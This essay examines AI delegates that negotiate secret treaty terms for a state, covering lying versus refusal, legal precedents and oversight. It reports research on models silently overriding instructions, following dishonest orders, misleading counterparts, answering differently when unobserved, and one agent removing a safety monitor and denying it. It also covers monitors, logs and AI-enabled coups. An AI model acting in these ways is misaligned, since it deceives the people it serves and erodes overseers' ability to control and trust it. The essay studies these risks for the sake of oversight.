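A delegate that disagrees with its instructions may change them silently instead of refusing openly. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 changed or weakened the instructions without saying so in 42.8 percent of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7 percent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 percent. The rates for legal tasks were 70.8 percent for the two Claude models and 19.9 percent for the others. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the models explicitly admitted to substituting their own judgement in about three quarters of the cases. No one asked the models to work out whom they served, so the results are only indirect evidence about a treaty negotiator. But A's president could reasonably worry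 that a delegate with doubts about the radar promise would soften its wording without saying so.

An AI that reasons about who its true principal is also gives other people a way to manipulate it. B's negotiators could tell the delegate that it really serves A's people, who want peace, and that it should therefore reveal how much the president will concede. The October 2025 Model Spec tells models not to let moral arguments in lower-ranked messages change how they interpret higher-ranked rules. A delegate that treated its loyalty as an open question would lose some of that protection.

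OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company taught models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the radar case, such training would give a private company a say in what an elected president could keep from a legislature. The legislature might welcome the company's influence in this case but regret it in a later one.

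The October 2026 Spec takes much the same position. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI. A delegate that followed it would tell the president that the legislature might object, and then wait for an answer.

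### Settling the answer before the talks

The critics are right about a delegate that decides for itself whom it serves, but A's institutions can settle that in advance. They could adopt a short charter for every AI negotiator the state uses. It might provide that the delegate negotiates for State A, that the president directs the talks and may keep terms from the public, and that the security committee may read every term. The office that sets up the delegate would put this text in the developer's instructions, which rank above the user's. If the president then ordered the delegate to shut out the committee, it would decline because the order conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, and it would not have to work out what democracy requires.

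The charter should also cover ways around it. Mowshowitz reports that, under the new Spec, models should not get around restrictions by delegating the forbidden act, so a delegate that follows the Spec would not have a second AI system write the secret letter. The charter should also include a procedure for when the president and the committee disagree about a law. For example, the delegate could keep the term confidential and pause the talks while a named court or legal officer decides.

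Whoever can edit the developer's instructions can change whom the delegate serves. If the president's staff control them, someone can delete the sentence about the committee the night before the talks, and the delegate will follow the new text with no sign that it was changed. Under the October 2025 Spec, agents should work within an agreed scope and record it, but the user or developer who approved the scope can change it. A would need a stricter rule, under which changes to the charter take effect only after an official outside the president's office approves them.

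OpenAI's fixed rules would still outrank the charter, and a government may dislike that in a system that negotiates its treaties. A state could run its own model instead, but that would give the president's staff more control over the training as well as the instructions. The people drafting a charter would also have little to guide them. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that little independent guidance exists even for the companies that write model specs.

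A model may also fail to follow a good charter. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its own Spec. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A's committee should therefore not rely on the delegate's obedience alone.

If A has no charter, the delegate should treat the president as the person authorised to speak for the state. It should follow lawful orders, including orders to keep secrets, and refuse to help with unlawful ones. Before the talks start, it should tell the president that it will not hide terms from anyone legally entitled to see them. It should store its record of the deal with the president's office so that the next president can read it.

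## Whether a delegate can keep a term secret without lying

An order to keep the radar promise quiet does not cover what the delegate should do when somebody asks about it. Suppose the delegate is presenting the settlement to A's legislature. A legislator who is not on the security committee, and has no legal right to read the terms, asks, "Did we promise anything else?"

| Answer | What the delegate might say | What the legislator will probably conclude |
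|---|---|---|
| The truth | "Yes, we will close the radar station within six months." | A traded the station for B's withdrawal |
| A refusal | "I will not discuss terms beyond the announcement." | Perhaps that there is another term |
| An evasion | "What matters is that B's army is going home." | Depends on whether the legislator notices |
| A misleading truth | "The agreement both leaders signed contains no other promise." | A promised nothing else |
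| A denial | "No." | A promised nothing else |

The misleading reply is true only because the president put the radar promise in a private letter. The evasion is harder to classify, because a legislator who notices it can treat it as a refusal and ask again, but one who misses it has been misled. In *The Artful Dodger* (2011), the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton had people watch a mock political debate in which a candidate gave the same answer about health care to different questions. Viewers tended to notice the dodge when the question had been about terrorism, but many missed it when the question had been about illegal drugs, which is closer to health care. A language model would presumably be good at finding a closely related subject, so an AI delegate's evasions would often mislead.

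### Is misleading better than lying?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that, other things being equal, misleading someone is no better than lying to them. Many people think a misleading truth is more respectable, and Bundy relied on this view when he wrote that the denials about the Jupiter missiles were usually true in the narrowest sense. In one of Saul's examples, a dying woman asks whether her son is well. The speaker saw him happy and healthy yesterday, but knows that he has since been killed. Saying "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" does not seem kinder or more honest than saying "he's fine". In another, a cook who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy uses peanut oil, then truthfully says that there are no peanuts in the meal. Nobody would think better of the cook for avoiding a lie.

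Saul accepts that someone who takes care to avoid a literal lie may have a better character than someone who doesn't. She also makes an exception for settings such as courtrooms, where the questioner's job is to press for a complete answer. American perjury law works this way. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had once had one, which was true, and did not mention his own. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because the lawyer should have followed up. The exception fits a legislature less well, because legislators can press for a complete answer only if they suspect that something is missing, and they have little reason to suspect a deep secret.

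The philosopher Jonathan Webber defends the usual view in *Liar!* (2013), a reply to Saul, by arguing that lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. People who catch someone misleading them learn to distrust that person's hints but can still trust the person's assertions, while people who catch a liar can't trust either. So if A's legislators knew that the delegate sometimes misled but never lied, they could ask, "Is there any promise, in any document or conversation, that you have not told us about?" The delegate would have to tell the truth or refuse to answer, whereas a delegate willing to lie could falsely say no.

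This is an advantage only for a listener who knows how the delegate behaves and has time to ask again. A legislator who hears that the signed agreement contains no other promise, and then votes, is no better off than if the delegate had denied that one existed. In *Better Lie!* (2014), Clea Rees goes further than Saul, arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits the listener's effort to work out what the speaker means. People who have been misled seem to partly agree. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers and colleagues found that negotiators who had misled others with true statements stressed that the statements were true, while their counterparts stressed that they had been misled. The counterparts judged the tactic especially harshly when negotiators used it to answer a direct question.

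A rule for AI delegates should therefore forbid misleading answers as well as false ones. Otherwise the president could move the promise into another document and achieve nearly everything a lie would. If the delegate may not tell the truth either, it has to refuse to answer.

### What a refusal gives away

A refusal can reveal the secret it is supposed to protect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one settlement in ten has a secret term, and that the delegate always refuses to answer when there is one. Let *r* be the share of the other settlements about which it also refuses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a refusal hides a term:

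0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × *r*)

If the delegate says "no comment" only when it has something to hide, *r* is 0 and the chance of a secret term after a refusal is 100 percent. If it also refuses in half of the cases where it has nothing to hide, the chance is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18 percent. If it always refuses, the chance is 10 percent, which is what the legislator believed before asking. The table shows the same calculation for 100 settlements, of which 10 have a secret term.

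| How often the delegate refuses when it has nothing to hide | Refusals | Refusals that hide a term | Chance that a refusal hides a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 | 100 percent |
| One time in ten | 19 | 10 | 53 percent |
| Half the time | 55 | 10 | 18 percent |
| Always | 100 | 10 | 10 percent |

A delegate that always refuses to answer can't reassure the legislature with a truthful "no", which it could have done in 90 of the 100 settlements. A president falsely accused of a secret concession will badly want the delegate to deny it, but each exception makes later refusals stronger evidence of a secret concession.

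A denial may not protect a secret any better. If the delegate always answered "no", whether or not there was a secret term, and everyone knew this, the legislator would ignore the answer and still think there was a 10 percent chance of one. A false denial lowers suspicion only if listeners think the delegate is more honest than it is.

The delegate also has to refuse narrower questions. Suppose a reporter already knows that A promised to close one of its 16 bases, and the delegate truthfully says no to wrong guesses but refuses to answer right ones. The reporter can ask whether the base is one of a particular eight, then ask about half of those that remain, and so on, identifying it in four questions. To keep the base secret, the delegate must refuse every question about which bases are in the deal, including those to which the answer is no.

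Even a perfect policy of refusing to comment cannot remove suspicions people already have. If the station's closure makes reporters think a secret trade is 60 percent likely, they will still think so after hearing "no comment."

### Neither confirming nor denying

Governments have a standard reply to such questions, which is that they can neither confirm nor deny. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that tried in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from the floor of the Pacific for the CIA. The CIA's cover story was that the billionaire Howard Hughes was mining the seabed. When reporters learned about the project, the CIA asked news organisations not to publish the story. The journalist Harriet Phillippi then used the Freedom of Information Act to request the CIA's records of its efforts to stop publication, and the agency replied that it could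 neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court allowed for such a reply, with conditions. The agency had to explain its reasons publicly in as much detail as it safely could, and a judge could examine secret evidence in private if that explanation was not enough. Newspapers had already reported the submarine story by then, so the CIA was mainly withholding official confirmation. Withholding confirmation can still be useful, because a government may be able to ignore a rumour about a rival but not the rival's admission.

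A Glomar response stops working once officials have said too much. In 2013 the same court rejected one about drone strikes, because President Barack Obama and other officials had discussed the strikes so openly that nobody could plausibly doubt the CIA's interest in them. A's delegate could have the same problem unless everyone who speaks for the government follows its policy of refusing every question about secret terms. If the president's press secretary announces in March that a fishing treaty has no hidden terms, reporters will wonder in June why nobody says the same about the settlement with B.

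An AI system could probably repeat a formula more consistently than a tired official. But it might answer thousands of questions about hundreds of deals, and reporters could compare its answers with what later became public. This could let them estimate *r* quite accurately, so small lapses that would go unnoticed in a human spokesperson might reveal a secret.

### Silence and false denial in *Basic v. Levinson*

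The US Supreme Court considered the same problem in a case about a merger. In 1976 a manufacturer called Basic began merger talks with Combustion Engineering. Over the next two years it publicly denied three times that any such talks were under way. In December 1978 its board approved an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud.

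In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the need to keep merger talks secret might bear on whether a company has to speak, but does not make a false statement about them unimportant to investors. The Court was answering the argument that companies should be allowed to deny merger talks because early publicity could wreck them. Whether the talks matter to investors depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would affect the company. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

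In a footnote the Court wrote that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5", and that "no comment" is generally equivalent to silence. It also considered the objection that "no comment" amounts to admitting that talks are under way. It said this may be true if companies truthfully deny false rumours and say "no comment" only when the rumours are right, but that companies could adopt other policies. The refusal calculation shows the same thing with numbers.

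The decision supports a rule that lets the delegate stay silent but not lie, though it doesn't settle the radar case. The Court's statement about silence applies only where there is no duty to disclose, and defenders and critics of secret terms disagree about whether A's president has a duty to tell the legislature. The law also requires companies to give investors regular financial reports, so a company's silence between reports has limits that a president's may not.

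### What OpenAI tells its models

The October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) has a section titled "Do not lie", under which a model should not, by default, mislead users, developers or third parties. It counts false statements as lies of commission, and deliberately withholding information as a lie of omission if the information would materially change someone's understanding of the truth. This is much broader than the definition of lying used so far. An announcement that mentions only B's withdrawal is a lie of omission by this standard.

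But the honesty rule has only user-level authority in the chain of command, so OpenAI, the developer or the user can override it with an explicit instruction, though not with an implied one. In one example, a company tells its chatbot not to admit which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot telling a user that it isn't sure. The delegate therefore may not lie to the legislator if the president only tells it to be discreet, but the rule does not stop it from lying if the president tells it to answer "no". OpenAI adds that using a model's answers to mislead others may break its usage policies. OpenAI might punish the government afterwards, but the legislature would already have heard the lie.

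A second exception covers information that a higher-ranking rule forbids the model to reveal. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. giving a good answer
2. refusing to answer
3. lying by omission
4. lying by commission
5. revealing the confidential information

OpenAI illustrates the ranking with a model under strictly confidential orders never to use the word "delve". If someone asks whether its instructions include the word, it should refuse to answer, because it would refuse regardless of what the instructions contained. If someone asks whether it recognises the opening words of the instruction, it should reply vaguely, as if it had never seen them, because it would normally answer such a question and a refusal would confirm the guess. If the person then demands a yes or no on whether it has seen the phrase recently, it should say no. The model may not lie to protect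 something it merely assumes is confidential.

OpenAI was thinking of people who try to trick a chatbot into revealing its instructions, and expected such questions to be very rare. A treaty term might not count as the same kind of protected information. If it did, the president's office could get the delegate to lie without ordering it to, just by marking the radar promise "strictly confidential". The delegate would first refuse to answer the legislator, but if a refusal would give the promise away, it would end up saying "no". OpenAI compares this to how a "high-integrity employee" protects confidential information. The comparison is reasonable when a stranger is probing for secrets, but an employee who gave the same answer to the company's own auditors would be acting with little integrity.

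It is only partly clear whether the version of 29 October 2026 keeps all this. Mowshowitz reports that users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and considers the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. So a president can probably still order a model to lie, as long as the rule against lying is still at user level. It is less certain that a lie still ranks above revealing a confidential term. According to Newsroom America, honesty and transparency now include being truthful about what the model knows and does, and OpenAI adjusted some of its defaults. Mowshowitz also gives the lying rule its own section in a comparison that focuses on changes, so the rule's details may well differ. The Spec had two smaller updates in between. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention lying when describing either, but both included unspecified minor edits.

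The new version does give more guidance on keeping confidences by staying silent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes a rule that what belongs in a private reply may not belong in an email to other people. For instance, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy. The model must also answer fully and correctly when a user asks how it used background information. If A's legislators were users of the delegate, one of them could ask whether it had used a confidential file to write the announcement. The two rules would then conflict, unless the delegate could refuse to answer without confirming that there was a file.

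A government can avoid relying on OpenAI's defaults by adding a ban on false denials to its charter for AI negotiators.

### Stricter proposals

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes holding AI systems to a higher standard than people. The law usually punishes only certain false statements, such as fraud or perjury, and often has to establish what the speaker intended. Because it may be hard to say what an AI system intends or believes, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Independent bodies could test systems before release and investigate complaints afterwards.

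This standard would rule out the delegate's denial whatever the president ordered. It would also help guard against the use of uninformed witnesses, as McCone apparently was in 1963. A's president could have a second AI system answer the legislature's questions without showing it the private letter. That system's "no" would be sincere, but it could count as a negligent falsehood because the system would have no good basis for being so confident. The careful answer would be "I have not been told of any other promise, and I may not have been told everything."

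Evans and colleagues mostly want to prevent false statements, but they recognise that a system could still mislead people by saying only true things. One remedy they discuss is to question the system further. A legislator could ask the delegate, "Would I change my mind about this deal if I knew everything you know?" A truthful delegate could not falsely answer no, but it could refuse to answer, so even this strict standard allows A to keep secrets. One danger is that whoever decides which statements count as true gains a lot of power. A government that ran the testing body could have it approve the government's own account of the settlement.

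Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, takes a different approach in the essay *Meta-Honesty* (2018), which is mainly about people. He thinks a good person might have to lie in extreme cases, such as to a Nazi officer searching for refugees. Refusing to answer would protect the refugees only if the person also refused when nobody was in the house, and someone who did this for everything they might ever need to hide could hardly hold an ordinary conversation. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that people should not lie where an unusually honest person would tell the truth, and that they should be completely honest when someone sincerely asks when they would lie. In return, the questioner should not use such questions to extract actual secrets.

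This rule is less strict than *Truthful AI* about lying but stricter about disclosing when the delegate might lie. Before the talks with B, a legislator could ask the delegate whether it would ever deny that a secret term exists. If it would, it must say so, and the legislature could then discount its denials or demand a different delegate. OpenAI does something similar by publishing the Spec, where anyone can read when its models may lie. But if a president privately told the delegate to answer "no," the legislature would not know that the default had changed.

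### When only a denial would keep the peace

The rule that a delegate may stay silent but may not lie is hardest to defend when silence would lead to deaths. Suppose B's troops are halfway home, and some officers in A's army would attack them if they learned that the president had traded away the radar station. A reporter asks the delegate on a live broadcast whether the president made that trade. The delegate has truthfully denied similar rumours before, so everyone would take a refusal to answer as a yes.

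Most people would probably want the delegate to lie, just as they would lie to a murderer who asked where a friend was hiding, though Kant thought even that lie was wrong. The officers have no right to start a war, and lying would not take a decision away from voters, at least for the moment.

But the delegate is in this position only because it answered the earlier questions. If it had refused them all, a refusal now would reveal nothing new. Better still, the government could give it no way of speaking to reporters, since an AI system, unlike a human envoy, can talk only to the people its operators connect it to. If someone must issue a denial, the president can do it, and voters who discover the lie can then punish the person who told it.

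These precautions will not always be enough. If people already think a secret trade is likely, a refusal may be enough to provoke the officers, and sometimes only a believed denial would calm them. The lie would use up some of the trust that makes denials work. Suppose the officers think there is a 60 percent chance of a trade, and that the delegate would falsely deny a real one a tenth of the time. After a denial they should think the chance is

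0.6 × 0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.13

If the lie comes out, and people decide that the delegate lies about such trades half the time, the same calculation gives 43 percent for the next denial, even if that denial is true. The damage could spread well beyond A if other governments and companies use the same model.

A rule that allowed lies only to prevent a war would have the same problem, because leaders could easily persuade themselves that a war was coming. The delegate would have to check their claim within minutes, using information the leaders had chosen to give it. So it seems better to forbid the delegate to lie even to prevent a war, and to leave any lie to the president. People might some day die because of that choice, and someone who thinks such emergencies are common, or that leaders rarely invent them, could reasonably reject it.

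### A vote that relies on silence

The rule can also be too permissive about silence. Suppose A's legislature is about to spend $400 million on fighter aircraft that depend on the radar station for early warning. No legislator has reason to think the station will close, so none asks about it. The delegate has not lied, but its silence could cost the country as much as a lie would.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a US securities case, the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that forbids misleading statements, but a half-truth can. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The president's announcement looks more like a half-truth, since it describes B's side of the deal and leaves out A's.

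The delegate could attach a notice to every settlement it announces, saying that the announcement may not include all the terms, but people tend to stop reading one they have seen many times.

For the aircraft vote, such a notice is too weak. The delegate should privately ask the president either to postpone the vote or to tell the legislators responsible for the purchase about the radar promise, and it should not help write a briefing that treats the station as permanent. If the legislators are voting on the settlement itself, as the union's members vote on their pay deal, keeping the promise from them defeats the purpose of the vote. Someone with the authority to stop the deal on the legislature's behalf has to see the promise first. If the president will not allow that, the delegate should not present the deal for a vote.

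## Whether AI delegates make secret deals harder to oversee

A human envoy who refused to leave the radar promise out when presenting the deal could also resign, complain to a colleague or call a legislator. Leaders who want to hide something have always had to consider that risk. An AI delegate reduces the number of people who know the secret, so a president who uses one may be able to hide more.

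### The argument from missing helpers

The worry can be broken into steps:

1. A leader who wants to hide a term needs helpers to negotiate it, write it down, carry it out and explain it away.
2. Human helpers can object, resign or leak, and leaders who expect this hide less.
3. AI delegates can do much of the helpers' work without objecting, resigning or leaking.
4. So a leader with AI delegates can hide more terms from more people.

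The earlier warning about "AI henchmen" applied this argument to illegal orders. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gave a more general version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people could seize a state. The report points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that a head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to nobody else. In one of its scenarios, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, which leaves fewer people to object to the next order. Forethought also expects such decisions to get less scrutiny in a crisis like the one A's president faces.

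Forethought's argument about coups assumed AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, far beyond what existed in April 2025. To hide a treaty term, a system only has to bargain, draft a private letter and keep quiet about it, and today's models can already do at least the first two. The argument about secret deals therefore depends less on future technology, although a secret deal usually does less harm than a coup.

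### How many people a secret needs

Helpers who know a secret are much more likely to reveal it than helpers who do not. Many people helped to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but only about nine Americans knew why. Even McNaughton, who organised the work, did not know. In the radar case, technicians would still have to switch off the station and take it apart, but the delegate would replace the envoy, the note-taker, the interpreter and the lawyer who drafts the private letter, all of whom would have known about the bargain.

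It is less clear that such people would have talked. As far as anyone knows, none of the nine leaked the missile trade, and Sorensen kept protecting the secret after both Kennedys were dead. Thomas Tamm did tell a reporter about secret surveillance, but the Bolsheviks revealed the Sykes-Picot agreement after taking power in Russia, and a foreigner, one of Thieu's former ministers, released Nixon's letters. If only A uses an AI delegate, people in B who know of the promise can still reveal it.

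Some invented figures show how much the number of people might matter. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 3 percent chance of revealing it within a year, whatever the others do. If *n* people know, the chance of exposure is

1 − 0.97ⁿ

The table applies the earlier formula for when concealment is worthwhile to this, with a gain of 10 from the settlement, a loss of 15 if the concealment is exposed, and a harm of 7 from false beliefs.

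| People who know | Chance of exposure within a year | Net gain if the leader ignores false beliefs | Net gain if the leader counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 percent | −1.4 | −8.4 |
| 9 | 24 percent | 4.0 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 11 percent | 7.1 | 0.1 |

A self-interested president who needed 20 helpers would not risk the secret. One who needed only nine would, but the country would lose. With four helpers, the country would also gain slightly, because the secret would be less likely to come out and wreck the settlement. The result for four helpers overstates the benefit of secrecy, because a secret known to fewer people will probably last longer and so do more harm.

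The figures also depend on people deciding independently. Leaders choose confidants for their loyalty, so a real inner circle may leak less than this. AI delegates are even less independent. If the president runs 20 copies of one model as negotiator, drafter and legal adviser, and gives them all the same facts, they will mostly reach the same judgement. If the model has a 3 percent chance of objecting, the chance that any copy objects stays close to 3 percent however many are at work, whereas each person added to a human team makes it more likely that someone will object.

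### Whether machines obey where people refuse

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and machines respond to dishonest orders. Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report the results of ten die rolls, and higher reports earned more money. Some asked for honest reports, and others asked the agent to report a six every time. In another experiment, the agent reported someone's earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross.

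Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95 percent of them in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. This is good evidence that replacing people with those models would have removed a restraint. But those models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. AlShikh's tests suggest that some newer models change even proper instructions without saying so, though A's legislature would learn nothing from that.

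The gap between people and machines is probably smaller for treaty secrets, because an aide who hears that silence will prevent a war may think silence is a duty, while cheating a charity is plainly wrong. Everyone in Kennedy's office went along with the secrecy. Köbis and colleagues also measured whether agents refused an order, not whether they would tell anyone about it. If an aide refuses to write a misleading briefing but tells no one, the president can ask somebody else.

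The experiments also showed that people ask for more dishonesty when they don't have to spell it out. About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they delegated to a simple program and had to specify what to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honesty. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent asked for honesty. Similarly, a president who would be ashamed to tell a delegate to deceive the security committee might tell it to get the settlement through with as little controversy as possible.

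Vague instructions seem to matter more here than whether the agent is a machine. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in the tax task. A president can be vague with human aides too, but an aide can ask what the president means, while an AI delegate given a goal and no instruction to ask may just choose a method.

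A government could try to fix this by putting a warning in the delegate's instructions. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings, ranging from a general reminder about fairness to an outright ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, especially when they added it to the end of the participant's message. In the radar case, the president writes that message and could leave the ban out. A general reminder in the operator's instructions would be much easier for a government to apply everywhere, but it did little to restrain three of the four models in the die-roll task.

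A's president can also choose the delegate. In a supplementary study, participants who saw several agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. The president could test five models on the same radar scenario and use the one that produces the fewest objections. Testing five diplomats this way would require telling all five about the plan.

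### Delegates that leak to the wrong people

An AI delegate helps a president keep a secret only if it follows orders, and current models often don't. Liu's benchmark of AI negotiators combines 252 consumer disputes and sales with seven counterparty tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. A model succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without betraying the principal's interests, exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence. The 17 open-weight models succeeded in 6 to 75 percent of test scenarios, while a careful rule-based program written with some knowledge of the test succeeded in 92 percent.

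Liu found that 48 percent of the 13,755 agreements the models reached broke at least one of these duties, with rates for individual models ranging from 18 to 96 percent. In some scenarios the principal raised the minimum acceptable terms partway through the talks, and 13 percent of the agreements reached after that met only the old minimum. A president who changed the radar instructions during the talks could not be sure the delegate was following the new ones.

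The agent had to keep all of these secrets from the counterparty, so the results do not show how well a model would hide the radar promise from its own side. The leaks also do not make up for the loss of human whistleblowers, because a delegate that reveals the president's limit to B does not inform A's legislature.

Fixing one fault may also leave another. On one model, Liu added software that blocked commitments the principal had not approved. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not check messages, so the model kept disclosing information. Prompts meant to make the model more loyal reduced breaches, but the share of talks that ended in agreement fell from 59 to 26 percent. With such prompts, A's delegate could keep the secret but fail to end the standoff.

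### Misleading without an order

Models sometimes mislead in negotiations even when keeping a secret is not their task. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested pairs of models that bargained over groceries. In some runs, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. A language model that could see everything rated the better-informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3.

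In one exchange, a seller whose true limit was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a fair price. Misleading the other side did not help, since the less-informed side usually got the better deal. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding only profit, it bargained harder and became less honest, by up to 0.72 of a point on the scale. A government that picked or trained its negotiators purely on results might get the same side effect.

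These models were misleading a counterpart, which people expect to some extent in haggling. That doesn't necessarily mean they would mislead the people they work for. But how a delegate follows a president's instruction to "be discreet" depends largely on its habits, and a model used to giving buyers technically true but misleading answers might do the same with a legislator.

The same model can also be honest in one setting and deceptive in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play six economic games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its move, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but broke them 62 percent of the time in a game where one player had to take a loss to save the rest.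 Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10 to 99 percent across the games.

Some of these broken announcements were harmless. In a game about diners splitting a bill, the Llama agents kept announcing that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left everybody better off. Repetition sometimes reduced the number of broken announcements. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the dinner game and 6 percent in the second, after they had seen the results. A's president will probably negotiate only one end to this standoff, so there may be no second round. A committee that tested the delegate on trade disputes could not assume the delegate would be as honest about a radar station.

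### Different answers for different listeners

An overseer who questions a delegate also has to consider who else will hear the answer. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents roles in a workplace, a university or a political coalition and had them discuss a decision, such as whether to endorse a bill. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that it was told would stay confidential. Nobody instructed the agents to agree or to win.

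In some versions, the role description pressured one agent not to disagree with its partner, for instance because it owed the partner a favour or would soon need the partner's support. That agent's public and confidential decisions differed 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent without such pressure. Results varied greatly between models.

| Model | No added pressure | Pressure from past dealings | Pressure from expected future dealings |
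|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 percent | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5 percent | 13 percent | 12 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 percent | 60 percent | 67 percent |
| Grok 4 | 0 percent | 85 percent | 71 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 percent | 92 percent | 91 percent |

Some agents explained why their public and confidential positions differed. One agent deciding on a promotion wrote confidentially that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", though it still thought the evidence for promotion was too weak.

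Similarly, a delegate that works for the president's office may defend the secrecy of the radar promise more strongly when the security committee questions it in the president's presence than in a closed session. So the committee should question it separately. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that the confidential answers show what a model produces for a different audience, not what it believes. The delegate might likewise adapt its answers to the committee. Its answers are more useful if members can compare them with a record of the talks.

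### Whether logs can replace witnesses

AI delegates can leave a far better record than human envoys do. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin left conflicting accounts of their meeting, but a government can store every message its AI delegate sends and receives, along with its drafts and written reasoning, and search them with software. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

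Some research on dishonest agents also supports this. In the games with the most broken announcements, Shi and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan, so someone who could read the plans would usually have known beforehand that the agent meant to break its word. There were exceptions. For example, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5 percent of its breaches in the game about paying to save the group. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision. Liu's checks also work from logs, and could be adapted to compare each promise in a deal with the authority the president gave.

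OpenAI has built a monitor that follows everything an agent does in a long task and can pause it, looking for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. When it pauses an agent, it alerts the user, who decides whether the work continues. In the radar case, the user is the president. The monitor might stop a delegate from giving away a naval exercise without permission, but it would not alert the legislature to a secret the president had ordered.

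The main weakness of the argument from logs is that whoever controls the logs can withhold some or all of them. An aide can leak a deal without the leader's cooperation, but reading the logs usually requires it. If the committee has no right to see the logs, replacing ten aides with a perfectly recorded AI delegate leaves it worse off, because it loses ten possible witnesses and gets no usable record in their place.

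An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much outsiders depend on the owner of the records. Agents that OpenAI was testing had joined an attack on another company, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study what had happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers spent six days at the company and read transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. It could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR, which led the investigation, was grateful for the access and considered it a good precedent. A president with something to hide would presumably be less forthcoming than a company that had asked for the investigation.

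METR has since argued for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access. But A's legislature may have to vote on the settlement within days.

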